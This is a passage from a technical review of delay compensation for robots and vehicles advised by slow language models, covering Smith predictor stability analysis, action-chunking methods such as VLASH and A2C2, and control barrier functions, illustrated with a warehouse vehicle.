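The 1 is the disturbance itself, which reaches the output immediately and at full size. The other term is the correction, which the factor e^(−ℓs) delays by ℓ seconds. A better model can't shorten this delay, because the derivation already assumes a perfect one, and neither can a stronger controller, because K only affects what happens afterwards. In the tank, a sudden disturbance of one unit stays at one unit for 93.9 seconds, then shrinks with a time constant of 12.5 seconds if the predictor has no filter.

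This is the most important fact about the Smith predictor for safety, because the events that injure people are disturbances, such as a person stepping into the aisle or a pallet falling off a rack. A new target is rarely urgent, since the operator can usually wait. The warehouse vehicle travels 10 m during the 5-second delay before it can act on advice about a disturbance, but only 0.2 m between a scan and the start of braking. The vehicle therefore has to rely on the scanner to avoid hitting the person, however good the predictor on the slower path is.

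The limit applies to any controller that receives no earlier sign of the disturbance. MathWorks derives the filter on y − yₙ that would remove the delay from the correction. This filter is e^(ℓs), an advance of ℓ seconds, and no device can implement it because its output would depend on future measurements. Disturbances that follow a pattern are an exception. If a conveyor drops a box into the aisle every 30 seconds, an engineer can include the boxes in the model so that the vehicle can slow down beforehand.

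Åström and Hägglund also calculate the total error that a disturbance causes, by adding up the deviation from the target over time. For a constant disturbance of one unit that enters together with the command, the total is

gℓ + 1/kᵢ,

where g is the plant's gain and kᵢ is Kp/Tᵢ. The first part depends only on the plant and its delay. For the tank it is 5.6 × 93.9 = 526, and the second part is 70, for a total of 596. The ordinary PI controller's total is simply 1/kᵢ, or 944. So the predictor settles more than four times as fast after a change of target but reduces the total error from a disturbance by only 37%. With the 20-second filter that MathWorks includes in its first design, the total is 708 and the reduction is 25%.

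Even this advantage comes partly from accepting a loop that tolerates less error in the plant model. Åström and Hägglund tune an ordinary PI controller and a simplified Smith predictor to tolerate similar model errors. The total error is then 2gℓ for the PI controller and 2.4gℓ for the predictor. They conclude that the predictor's main benefit is a better response to new targets.

A predictor can also amplify some disturbances. If a disturbance rises and falls once every 2ℓ seconds, or about every 10 seconds for a 5-second delay, each correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. When K is strong enough to follow the oscillation, the output swings almost twice as far as it would with no controller.

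### When the model is wrong

Let Gₚ and Tₚ be the real plant and its delay, and Gₙ and Tₙ the model's versions, where each T stands for a factor of the form e^(−ℓs). The model's error is

E = GₚTₚ − GₙTₙ.

(Where Wafi first defines E, a misprint makes the two terms identical, so that E would always be zero. The later parts of the paper use the correct definition.) The signal that K acts on is then (Gₙ + E)U + D, so the error works like an extra, unwanted piece of plant inside the loop. The denominator becomes

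1 + KGₙ + KE = (1 + KGₙ)(1 + M), where M = KE/(1 + KGₙ).

M is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies the effect of the error. If M is smaller than 1 at every frequency, the effect shrinks on each trip and the loop is stable. Engineers call this requirement on M the small-gain condition. Wafi proves that it guarantees stability when the plant and model are stable, the delays are constant, and the controller is linear and would stabilise the delay-free model.

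If only the delay is wrong, M is Φ₀·(Tₚ − Tₙ), where Φ₀ = KG/(1 + KG) is the response the loop would have without a delay. At a frequency of ω, two delays that differ by Δℓ seconds differ in effect by 2·|sin(ωΔℓ/2)|, which is never more than ω·|Δℓ|. The loop is therefore stable whenever

|Δℓ| · ‖sΦ₀‖∞ < 1.

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest size of sΦ₀ at any frequency.

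For the tank, Φ₀ is 1/(12.5s + 1). The size of sΦ₀ never exceeds 1/12.5, so the bound guarantees stability for any delay mismatch below 12.5 seconds. The two altered tanks had mismatches of 3.9 and 6.1 seconds, as well as errors in gain and time constant. With all these errors included, M is at most about 0.42 for one tank and 0.56 for the other, so both loops are stable. The 20-second filter raises the mismatch limit to 32.5 seconds but slows the correction of disturbances.

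A faster loop, with Φ₀ = 1/(2s + 1), would cover 63% of a change in 2 seconds if there were no delay. The bound guarantees its stability only for a mismatch below 2 seconds. For loops of this form, this limit always equals the time constant. To keep the guarantee with a language model whose latency varies by 30 seconds, the time constant would have to be above 30 seconds, which is too slow for steering a vehicle.

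A loop that fails this test may still be stable, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The manual *Analysis and controller-design of time-delay systems using TDS-CONTROL* (2023) describes software that finds the exact boundary by computing the values of s at which the denominator is zero, for many combinations of delay and mismatch. For Φ₀ = 1/(2s + 1) and a predictor set to 5 seconds, the same kind of calculation shows that the loop is stable for every constant delay from 0 to about 12.4 seconds, while the bound covers only delays between 3 and 7 seconds. Near 12.4 seconds, the loop would oscillate for a long time after every change, so a designer would want to stay well below that limit.

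The tolerable mismatch depends mostly on the speed of the loop. In the example with a 1-second time constant, Åström and Hägglund designed K for a fast response. The loop became unstable when the real delay was 27% longer than a modeled delay of 2 seconds, or 7% longer than one of 8 seconds. Both errors are a little over half a second. A faster loop therefore requires a more precise estimate of the delay, whether the delay is short or long.

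### Unstable plants

The Smith predictor fails on most unstable plants, meaning those that drift further and further from the target when left alone. A humanoid robot balancing on its feet is one example. The formula for disturbances explains why. If a deviation in such a plant grows like e^(at), its transfer function G is infinite at s = a. For a disturbance that enters together with the command, the output is

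G·e^(−ℓs) · (1 − KG/(1 + KG)·e^(−ℓs)) · D.

At s = a, G is infinite, so KG/(1 + KG) equals 1 and the part in brackets equals 1 − e^(−aℓ). The bracketed part can cancel the infinite G only if it is zero, which requires a to be zero. For any positive a, even a tiny disturbance grows without limit. The formula for the response to a new target can still look perfect, because the growing part does not appear in it.

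The exception is a = 0, where the plant adds up its input and holds its value when the input is zero. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022), in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, confirm that the Smith predictor can stabilise a plant with one such integrator but not other unstable plants. A vehicle's position is such a plant if the vehicle accepts speed commands. If it accepts acceleration commands, the plant contains two integrators and the exception doesn't apply. Åström and Hägglund show that even with one integrator, a constant disturbance leaves a permanent error proportional to the delay.

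Cao and colleagues study how the brain copes with slow nerves. Other researchers have suggested that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, works like a Smith predictor when a person reaches for something. Cao and colleagues point out that this cannot explain how people keep their balance, since a standing body is unstable. They propose a state estimator, which continually uses the delayed measurements to correct the model's estimate of the plant's current state, whereas the model in a Smith predictor runs on commands alone.

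Pyrkin and Kalinin (2025), in *Modified Smith Predictor for Unstable Linear Systems*, add a correction term to the predictor and reset one of the controller's internal variables to zero at regular intervals. They prove that the plant then returns to its target. Their proof requires a linear plant with exactly known equations, measurements of its full state, and a known, constant delay. These requirements are stricter than Smith's in some respects, and a vehicle that relies on a language model meets few of them.

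### Delays that change from one answer to the next

All of the guarantees so far apply to constant delays, but a language model's delay changes with every answer. *From classical to Networked Control* (Steinberger and Horn, 2020) reviews several designs that measure the network delay and keep adjusting a Smith predictor to its latest or average value. None of these designs came with a stability analysis that accounted for the variation in delay.

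Steinberger and Horn simulated an unstable plant with a 5-second delay and a modified predictor that can stabilise it. The sensor sent one measurement per second over a network that added 0 to 4 seconds of delay, so measurements could arrive together or out of order. Under a common stability test, the loop should have stayed stable with up to 5 seconds of additional delay. But it became unstable when several measurements arrived at once and the controller used the oldest. They then derived a small-gain test that accounts for how the controller chooses among measurements. It guarantees stability for up to 4 seconds of variation if the controller ignores any measurement older than one it has already used, but only up to 2 seconds if the measurements aren't numbered and the controller therefore can't tell which is newest.

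When a vehicle sends overlapping requests to a language model, an answer based on an earlier image may arrive after one based on a later image and replace it. Numbering the images and discarding answers that arrive out of order prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

In *Predictor-based networked control under uncertain transmission delays* (2015), the sensor and controller have synchronised clocks, so the controller can use timestamps to calculate the exact age of each measurement. The delay between the controller and the motors remains uncertain, because it has not happened yet when the controller chooses a command. A vehicle can likewise use the capture time of a camera image to calculate how old the image is when the model's answer arrives. Until then, it cannot know whether the answer will take 5 seconds or 50.

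Another approach is to make the delay constant by having the software hold every answer until it reaches a fixed age, chosen to cover the slowest one. If that age is 10 seconds, answers that arrive after 3 and 9 seconds both take effect after 10, so the predictor can use a delay of exactly 10 seconds. *Optimal Delay Compensation in Networked Predictive Control* (2025) treats this maximum as a crucial design choice because it sets both how far ahead the controller predicts and the longest delay it can compensate for. The paper counts the delay from the measurement until a command based on it reaches the plant, including computing time, so its definition of delay is close to the age of advice.

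This artificial delay makes most answers older than they need to be, and *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) names it as the main drawback of its own method. The delay also makes the disturbance problem worse, because the period without any correction now lasts as long as the slowest answer takes, even when an answer arrives quickly.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how widely the delays vary. In *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems*, Vatanski, Georges and colleagues used link speeds and traffic to calculate that the longest possible delay in a small factory network was about 3.5 milliseconds in each direction. In their simulation, the varying delay made an ordinary controller unstable, and a Smith predictor based on the upper bound made it stable again. A controller designed for uncertain delays performed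 even better.

Nobody can calculate such a limit for a language model on a shared cloud service. In the robot-arm experiments, covering even 99% of GPT-6 Astra's answers would have meant holding each one for 110.7 seconds, about seven times the median response time. The vehicle should act on a warning such as "stop, chemical spill" as soon as it arrives, without holding it back.

### A learned controller inside a Smith predictor

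Wafi's study tests whether the scheme still works when K is a neural network. Wafi trained the network with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns by trial and error to choose commands from a continuous range. The training used a simulated plant with no delay and gave the highest reward for keeping the output within 0.1 of the target. Wafi then froze the network and connected it to plants with delays of 5 to 300 seconds, with and without a Smith predictor. The simulations come from an earlier conference paper, and the 2026 study adds most of the stability analysis.

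The plant had a gain of about 3.8, a time constant of 156 seconds and a valve that stuck until the command moved far enough. Wafi also tested an unstable version of the plant. For comparison, the study included two classical controllers, a PID controller (a PI controller that also responds to the error's rate of change) and a linear-quadratic regulator (which uses the plant's equations to balance accuracy against control effort).

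Without a predictor, the network controlled the stable plant well for delays below about 20 seconds and worse for longer ones. The classical controllers also got worse, and their outputs diverged at 300 seconds. On the unstable plant, the network already tracked the target less well at a delay of 10 seconds. With the predictor, its tracking on that plant was similar at all the delays shown.

That last result is surprising, because the Smith predictor should fail on this plant. Wafi cautions that simulations of limited length don't establish stability, and the study's theorem excludes unstable plants. The simulated model may also match the plant so closely that there is very little error to grow during the run. On a real machine, differences between the model and the plant would introduce error from the start. The published plots don't show the stable plant with the predictor, where a benefit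 would be expected in theory.

The study gives some support to training a controller without delays and adding delay compensation afterwards. The small-gain condition applies to linear controllers, so it doesn't cover the network directly. Wafi also derives a way to estimate an unknown constant delay from recorded commands and measurements, but doesn't use it in the simulations or prove that a predictor could safely update its delay that way while running.

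Only K was a learned network in these tests. The predictor still used equations for the plant and computed y − yₙ numerically. A language model could replace K if software gave it a prediction of the present situation instead of an old image. Software may be able to predict a vehicle's own position without a full plant model. But no equation produces yₙ for the spill, and y − yₙ can't be computed by subtracting sentences about solvent on the floor.

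## Predicting the machine's own motion without a plant model

A Smith predictor estimates measurements that have not arrived yet, such as the temperature of water still in the pipe. In the warehouse vehicle, by contrast, the wheel sensors and laser scanner supply fresh measurements, and only the language model's decision is late. The vehicle can therefore calculate its current position without a plant model, but it must check whether a decision made for an earlier position and scene still fits.

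The vehicle and other objects may have moved since the camera took the image. The vehicle has measured its own movement, so it can correct for that with simple geometry, however long the delay.

### Moving old advice to the present position

Suppose the model responds to an image with "stop in 12 m". By the time the vehicle acts on this, it has driven 10 m, so it should stop in 2 m. If it ignored its own motion, it would stop 10 m too late. The vehicle needs 1.2 m to stop, so 2 m is enough. If the advice were more than 5.4 seconds old, less than 1.2 m would remain and the vehicle would overshoot.

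This correction requires the image's capture time and a log of the vehicle's positions. The log records how the vehicle actually moved, including any sluggishness caused by a heavy load, so the vehicle doesn't need a model of how its motors respond to commands. The only plant property it still needs is the braking distance.

If the vehicle has turned, subtracting the distance travelled gives the wrong answer. Let x and y be the distances ahead and to the left at which the model placed a point when the camera took the image. Since then, the vehicle has moved a metres forward and b metres to the left, measured along the same directions, and has turned left by an angle θ. The point is now

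x′ = cos θ · (x − a) + sin θ · (y − b) metres ahead and

y′ = −sin θ · (x − a) + cos θ · (y − b) metres to the left.

Suppose the model tells the vehicle to stop at a point 6 m ahead and 8 m to the left, 10 m away in a straight line. During the delay, the vehicle drives 4 m straight on, turns left through a quarter circle with a radius of 2 m, and continues for 2.86 m. It has driven 10 m in total, so subtracting that from the original distance would leave zero and the vehicle would brake at once. In fact, a is 6 m, b is 4.86 m and θ is 90 degrees, so the point is still 3.14 m straight ahead.

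This correction keeps the point fixed to the floor. The early fix in DrivingBench instead moved the planned path along with the car, so turns began too late. CORE gets the same benefit as this correction by marking unsafe areas on a map of the floor.

Steering advice also becomes safer in this form. If the model's answer is "turn 10 degrees left" and the vehicle has already turned 6 degrees left since the image was taken, only 4 degrees remain. Without the subtraction, the vehicle would repeat corrections it had already made and start to weave. A Smith predictor also accounts for past commands, but it calculates their effects from a plant model, whereas the vehicle can measure them. Once the advice names a fixed place or heading, the fast loop can steer towards it using current measurements, so the delay makes the target arrive later without making the vehicle follow it less steadily.

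Measured motion has errors too. If the wheel sensors are off by 2%, the vehicle's estimate of the 10 m travelled is off by 0.2 m, and the true distance left is between 1.8 and 2.2 m. An error of 2 degrees in θ shifts a point 3 m away by about 0.1 m. Wheels can slip on a wet floor, which makes the log wrong unless another sensor, such as the scanner, checks it against fixed objects like racks. The correction also can't fix an error in the model's original estimate. If the pallet was 11 m away when the model estimated 12 m, the corrected distance is still a metre too long.

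The table shows what the correction does to different kinds of advice after the vehicle has driven 10 m straight ahead in 5 seconds.

| Advice based on the image | Corrected advice | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop in 12 m" | Stop in 2 m | Whether the obstacle has moved |
| "Turn left at the rack 14 m ahead" | Turn left in 4 m | Whether the side aisle is still free |
| "Slow to 1 m/s" | Slow to 1 m/s | Whether the reason for slowing still applies |
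| "The aisle is clear for 25 m" | The next 15 m were clear 5 seconds ago | Whether anyone has entered since |

As the last row shows, the method can use the vehicle's own motion to update the position, relative to the vehicle, of the floor the model described, but it cannot detect anyone who has since walked onto it.

### Planning for where the robot will be

Researchers working on vision-language-action models have developed other substitutes for a plant model. The vision-language-action model computes each short sequence of movements, called an "action chunk", while the robot carries out the previous one.

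Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, correct for the robot's motion before the model computes, whereas the warehouse vehicle does so afterwards. Suppose the robot is in state s₁ and will carry out two more movements, a₁ and a₂, before the next chunk is ready. Its state will then be

s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂.

The software gives the model the current image and s₃, so the new chunk starts from where the robot will be. Of these methods, this one is most like the Smith predictor, because both add up the effects of commands still under way. But it predicts only the robot's own state, and its "plant model" is a sum of position changes, which works because the robot carries out each change almost exactly.

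Tang and colleagues found that existing models mostly ignored the state they were given and relied on the image. They retrained the models on examples that paired one image with several later states and the correct movements for each. Because the image alone no longer determined the right movement, the models had to use the state.

In Kinetix, a simulator of fast physical tasks such as throwing and catching, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs with a delay of four control periods, compared with 51.2% for switching to each new chunk without correction. A real robot arm returned 11 of 20 table tennis serves using VLASH and none using any of the three other methods tested.

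The method assumes that the robot will do what its commands specify. For motors that take speed or force commands, the sum is only an approximation. Tang and colleagues also point out that the future surroundings remain unknown. This probably explains why VLASH failed in the toy-bear experiment, where the target moved.

A designer could imitate VLASH with a language model by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "you will be 10 m further on when your answer takes effect". But the software would have to estimate how long the answer will take, and the forecast would be wrong if the scanner stopped the vehicle before then. Correcting the answer after it arrives avoids both problems. The added sentence could still be useful for choosing between routes, because a model told that the vehicle will be past a junction won't recommend turning there.

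### Keeping the movements already under way

Two consecutive action chunks can each be reasonable but incompatible. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is passing over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that goes under it. Switching at once causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two plans can produce a poor path that matches neither plan.

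Real-time chunking treats the movements the robot will carry out during the delay as fixed and has the model fill in the rest of the new chunk to match, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. It doesn't predict anything about the surroundings. Later movements from the old chunk also influence the new one, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 the further ahead they lie. The software fixes enough movements to cover the longest of its recent delays.

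Black and colleagues tested this in 480 runs on two-armed robots, with tasks such as striking a match, folding laundry and plugging in a network cable. With this method, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not reduce the rate at which the robots completed work. A robot that paused between chunks slowed down as the delay grew. With the added delays, two methods based on averaging shook the arms so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

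The main weakness is that the software can't adjust the fixed movements to new events. The delay also can't exceed half the length of a chunk, because each chunk needs enough old movements to cover the current delay and enough new ones to cover the next delay. The chunks in these tests had 50 movements of 20 ms each, which allows a delay of at most 0.5 seconds. To cover a 5-second delay, each chunk would have to be 10 seconds long, with half of it fixed. The warehouse vehicle would then be committed to its next 10 m of driving.

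Filling in the rest of the chunk also takes extra computation, which adds to the delay. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training. They gave the model the first few correct movements of each recorded example and trained it to produce only the rest, randomly varying how many movements they gave it to simulate different delays. This version performed about as well as the original on a real robot making espresso and building cardboard boxes, and reduced the average delay from 135 to 108 ms. However, the designer has to choose the range of delays before training, which for the real robot was up to 200 ms.

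### Correcting old plans with new images

The methods so far use an old image and try to compensate for its age. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces A2C2, which adds a small network that runs in every control period. The network takes the latest observation (including the newest image), the movement that the large model planned for this moment, that movement's position in the chunk, and some of the large model's internal features. It outputs a correction, which the software adds to the planned movement.

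To train the small network, the researchers had the large model plan movements for recorded demonstrations. The small network then learned to predict the difference between each planned movement and the one the human or expert program had made. The large model did not change. On a set of simulated arm tasks, with a delay of 10 control periods and 40 movements carried out per chunk, the correction raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%. It also helped without any delay, because a long chunk becomes outdated while the robot carries it out.

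A2C2 observes the current scene, so it doesn't need to predict how the scene has changed. It can fail when the situation looks unlike the demonstrations, because its training doesn't determine the correction there. It also works by adding a correction to the advice, such as 2 cm to a planned movement of 10 cm, so the advice must be numerical and can't be an instruction such as "do not enter".

DASH, the humanoid system introduced earlier, doesn't predict the slow model's features either. According to *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, its fast part combines old features from the slow model with a new image processed by its own vision network. During training, the researchers gave the slow model an image from a random earlier moment, so the fast part learned how much to rely on old features.

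The extra vision network and the random ages in training both improved success. In simulation, with a slow model of 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 69.5% with both, 55.0% without the vision network, and 62.3% without the random ages. The last figure is slightly worse than the 63.6% for a robot that waited for the slow model. The slow models took only 53 to 193 ms, and the tasks were nearly static, so these tests give little evidence about sudden changes or delays of several seconds.

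New images can also show that an old plan has failed. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor that watches the scene while the robot carries out a chunk. If the robot's progress keeps deviating from the monitor's predictions, the software drops the remaining movements and plans again. This is probably more useful for the warehouse vehicle than adding corrections, because the vehicle can discard advice it cannot repair.

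### Learning how scenes usually change

A robot can sometimes learn to anticipate its surroundings. For example, a cup on a conveyor belt moves at a steady speed, so a robot can estimate where it will be from an old image. In *DEFLECT*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this using recordings, where the "future" image is available.

For each moment in a recording, a frozen copy of the model plans one chunk from the image at that moment and another from a slightly later image. The researchers then train the model to prefer the second chunk while seeing only the inputs it would have in use. The model learns how plans tend to change over a typical delay and needs no extra computation when the robot is running.

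In Kinetix, at a delay of four control periods, this raised the success rate to 86.1%, 4.2 percentage points above VLASH. For GR00T N1.7 on simulated arm tasks, it improved on uncorrected switching by 22.7 points at the same delay.

The training labels come from the timestamps. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the later chunk would have worked better in each case, and they acknowledge that it sometimes won't. The method can learn only changes that are predictable from an old image, so it can't learn to anticipate a person stepping out from behind a rack when the image shows no sign of them.

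In *CauSyncVLA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large model turns an image into internal features, and a smaller network uses them to plan movements. A third network is trained to estimate the features the large model would produce from an image taken now. Its inputs are the last real features, the robot's measured positions since then and the commands the robot has carried out.

The researchers tested which inputs mattered by comparing the resulting movements with those planned from fresh features. With old features, the mean squared error was 0.104. Giving the predictor only the features' age reduced the error to 0.072, adding the robot's start and end positions reduced it to 0.046, and the full motion history reduced it to 0.010. Most of the benefit therefore came from the robot's own measured motion, as in the "stop in 12 m" example.

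*CauSyncVLA* also reuses the unfinished part of its previous plan, shifting it to the latest measured position before refining it. On a real arm, the whole system succeeded in 87.0% of trials, compared with 72.5% for a version that waited for each image.

Pan and colleagues say that their predictor doesn't identify how the outside scene changes. Tests with altered scenes are consistent with this. Reusing the old plan helped when the sensors were noisy or the robot started from an unusual position, but starting from scratch worked better when the camera's viewpoint or the layout of the objects had changed.

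DASH and *CauSyncVLA* also need access to the large model's internal features. A vehicle that uses a general-purpose model over a cloud service usually doesn't have this access, because it receives only text.

### A comparison with longer delays

Tests of these methods used different models and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four of them under common conditions, with delays of up to 20 control periods. At 50 control periods per second, a common rate for robot arms, 20 periods last 400 ms. A model running on a slow cloud service would take about 13 periods.

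The table gives approximate success rates on 40 simulated arm tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, with ten runs per task at each delay.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 control periods |
|---|---|---|
| Switching without correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training (delays up to 8) | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH (trained on delays up to 16) | 57–61% | 56% |
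| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking performed best when there was no delay but was among the worst methods at long delays. As the delay grows, the fixed movements take up more of each chunk, and the robot spends more time carrying out a plan based on an old image. A2C2 performed best at delays of four periods or more. It also did best in Kinetix, where it solved more than 90% of the tasks at a delay of eight periods, while uncorrected switching solved fewer than 40%. The small network took about 7 ms per correction, while the large model took 405 ms to produce a chunk.

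The figures for VLASH are an upper limit because they rely on the robot's true future states, which a real robot would not have. Agouzoul followed the original developers in taking these states from the recordings, since LIBERO uses different quantities for the robot's movements and its state, and the software couldn't simply add the movements to the state. The figures still suggest that in a nearly static scene, an accurate estimate of the robot's own position makes up for most of the delay. The warehouse vehicle can get such an estimate from its sensors because it makes its correction after the delay, when the motion has already happened.

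In Kinetix, training VLASH on delays of up to 15 periods lowered its performance by nearly 10 percentage points when the real delay was short. A language model's response times vary far more than these delays, so a single training range would suit many of its answers poorly.

These tests were all run in simulation, each with a fixed delay. A2C2's advantage also depends on having a current image in every control period. Fresh images also helped more than VLASH did in the toy-bear experiment, which supports the general pattern on a real robot.

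### Thinking at 5 Hz and driving at 20 Hz

*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* divides the work in the same way for a simulated car. A language model with 7 billion parameters follows the route instructions and adds a new image to its stored features every 0.2 seconds. A network about a twentieth of that size reads these features and the current image, and plans a path every 0.05 seconds. The stored features are never more than 0.15 seconds older than the current image, and the researchers trained the small network with features of random ages.

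They compared this with an older system, LMDrive, which computes a new command every other control period and repeats the previous one in between. They also ran the new network at LMDrive's slower rate to separate the effect of the network from the effect of computing commands more often.

| | LMDrive, 10 Hz | New network, 10 Hz | New network, 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the route completed | 37.0% | 82.1% | 94.0% |
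| Overall driving score | 28.8 | 34.0 | 32.9 |
| Departures from the route per km | 25.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |

Fresher commands kept the car on its route and reduced red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. They did not improve the overall score, which also includes traffic violations and collisions. The new system hit fixed objects less often than LMDrive did (2.2 times per kilometre instead of 10.3) but hit other vehicles much more often (11.2 times instead of 3.2). The paper attributes the increase in vehicle collisions mainly to training data with few examples of dense traffic, and partly to the car getting further and so meeting more traffic.

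On eight long routes in an unfamiliar town, the new system completed 85.4% of the distance and LMDrive 12.7%, yet LMDrive scored higher because it spent much of its time standing still. Collisions matter more than route completion in a safety loop, and fresh commands don't prevent them if the network hasn't learned to handle traffic. A designer who looked only at route completion would miss this and conclude that the delay problem was solved.

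### Sudden events

Most of these methods make a robot's movements smoother or more accurate, which is different from making it react sooner. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, work out how long a robot takes to respond to an event that happens at a random moment. If the event comes just before the camera takes an image, the robot responds after one delay, L. If it comes just after, the robot has to wait for the next image as well. With an interval of E between images, the reaction time is therefore spread evenly between L and L + E, with an average of

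L + E/2.

For a robot that stands still while the model computes, the average reaction time is 1.5L + E/2, where E is now the time spent executing each chunk. Letting the robot keep moving saves only half a delay on average. More frequent requests can save more. On their fastest hardware, Tang and colleagues calculated a worst-case reaction time of 546 ms for a robot that waits and 46 ms for VLASH. Under Lu and colleagues' formula, moving during the computation would reduce the 546 ms only to about 523 ms. The rest of the improvement comes from starting a new computation as soon as the last one ends.

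The warehouse vehicle's L and E are both 5 seconds, so it takes 5 to 10 seconds to react to a sudden event. Neither correcting for its own motion nor VLASH would shorten this, because knowing where the vehicle will be doesn't reveal a person who stepped out after the camera took the image.

Lu and colleagues shorten L by producing the first movement in one computing step instead of ten, then sending it to the robot while the model computes the rest. A language model could similarly write "stop" before its explanation, so that the vehicle could act on that first word. But the model would then have to decide before writing out any reasoning.

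### Longer delays and unknown errors

The warehouse vehicle's 5-second delay is 12.5 times the longest delay in Agouzoul's comparison and more than 30 times the greatest lag in the driving system. Pan and colleagues came closest to it in a test that used features up to 45 control periods old, or 2.25 seconds at 20 periods per second. Their predictor's error remained about a tenth of the error from using the old features unchanged. However, the test measured planned movements on recorded data, where a bad prediction couldn't lead the robot into a situation that the recordings didn't cover.

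Even if a learned predictor gave good results at 5 seconds, it would usually come with only an average error on test data, which doesn't limit its error in an unfamiliar scene. That average can't support the Smith predictor's stability guarantee, which depends on a known bound on the mismatch.

A predictor's average error can even measure the wrong quantity. When Pan and colleagues trained their predictor only to reproduce the large model's features, its feature error was lower than the final version's (0.285 versus 0.320), but the error in the resulting movements was twice as large and the success rate was lower (85.6% versus 92.8%). Some small errors in the features had large effects on the robot's movements.

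An engineer who wants a guarantee therefore has to limit the error by other means, which is feasible for the vehicle's own motion. If tests show that the distance measurement is never off by more than 2% on a dry floor, the vehicle can begin braking 0.2 m early after driving 10 m, and "stop in 2 m" still leaves enough room. For a corrective network, the software could cap the output. If the network can never shift the vehicle's path by more than 10 cm, adding 10 cm to every safety clearance covers the largest possible shift. A prediction that the aisle is still clear can't be capped in this way, because it is either right or wrong.

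## Bounding what the surroundings can do during the delay

An engineer can put an upper bound on how far a worker visible in the camera image could walk in 5 seconds, even though nobody can calculate whether the aisle will still be clear by then. If the vehicle stays out of the whole area the worker could have reached, it can avoid the worker without predicting where they went.

People and other vehicles don't respond to the controller's commands in a known way, as the plant does. A braking command largely determines how quickly the warehouse vehicle slows down, but a worker who sees the vehicle coming may stop, hurry across or carry on reading a label. These movements are disturbances, which a Smith predictor leaves uncorrected for the whole delay. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) therefore computes a region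 for each road user instead of a path, covering every position the road user could reach under stated assumptions, such as a maximum acceleration.

### Control barrier functions

To use such a limit, the fast loop needs a rule for choosing commands. Control barrier functions provide one. The engineer defines a number h that is positive while the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The tutorial *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving the set of states where h is at least zero. A controller achieves this by choosing only commands that satisfy

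ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A simple choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive number. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Suppose a car follows another that drives at a constant 8 m/s, and its speed v must not exceed 2 m/s for each metre of the gap d. Then h = 2d − v. The gap changes at a rate of 8 − v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so ḣ = 2(8 − v) − u. With γ = 3, the condition becomes

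u ≤ 2(8 − v) + 3(2d − v).

If the follower is driving at 10 m/s with a gap of 6 m, h is 2 and the car may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At a gap of 5.5 m, it must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At 5 m, where h reaches zero, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more.

The driver, a planner or a language model can request any acceleration, and the software reduces the request only when it exceeds this limit. For machines with several commands, the software solves a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem, to find the permitted combination closest to the requested one. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the method on cruise control and lane keeping.

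### When the surroundings move

The example assumed that the car ahead never changes speed. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, replace h with an environmental control barrier function, H(x, e). Here x is the state of the machine and e is the state of its surroundings, such as the position of the car ahead. The rate of change then has two parts:

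Ḣ = (∂H/∂x)·ẋ + (∂H/∂e)·ė.

The controller can influence the first part through its commands, but it can only estimate the second, which comes from the motion of the surroundings. In the car-following example, the second part is twice the speed of the car ahead.

Estimates have errors, so Molnar and colleagues subtract a margin C:

Ḣ − C ≥ −α(H).

The controller calculates H and Ḣ from estimates, and C is large enough to cover the worst-case effect of errors in those estimates. If the estimated position of the car ahead is off by at most ε₁ metres and its estimated speed by at most ε₂ m/s, then C = 6ε₁ + 2ε₂ in this example. The 6 comes from multiplying the 2 in H by γ. Choosing C this way requires known limits on the errors.

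In the paper's first simulation, the car ahead braked at 2 m/s² while the follower's sensors overstated its position by 1 m and its speed by 1 m/s. The follower left the safe set without the margin but stayed inside with a margin for errors of up to 1.4 m and 1.4 m/s. With that margin, C is 11.2 m/s², which adds about 1.9 m to the gap when both cars travel at the same measured speed.

### Adding a delay

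If commands take effect τ seconds late, a command chosen now has to be safe for the situation τ seconds from now. Molnar and colleagues handle this in three steps:

1. The controller predicts the machine's own state after τ seconds, from its present state and the commands already on their way.
2. It predicts the surroundings at the same moment and states how wrong that prediction could be. For the car ahead, it assumes constant speed. If that car can't brake or accelerate harder than a, the predicted speed is off by at most aτ and the predicted position by at most aτ²/2.
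3. It applies the barrier condition to both predictions, with C enlarged to cover these errors. In the example, C = 6·(aτ²/2) + 2·aτ.

Their proof also assumes that the machine stays safe for the first τ seconds, because the controller can't recall commands it has already sent.

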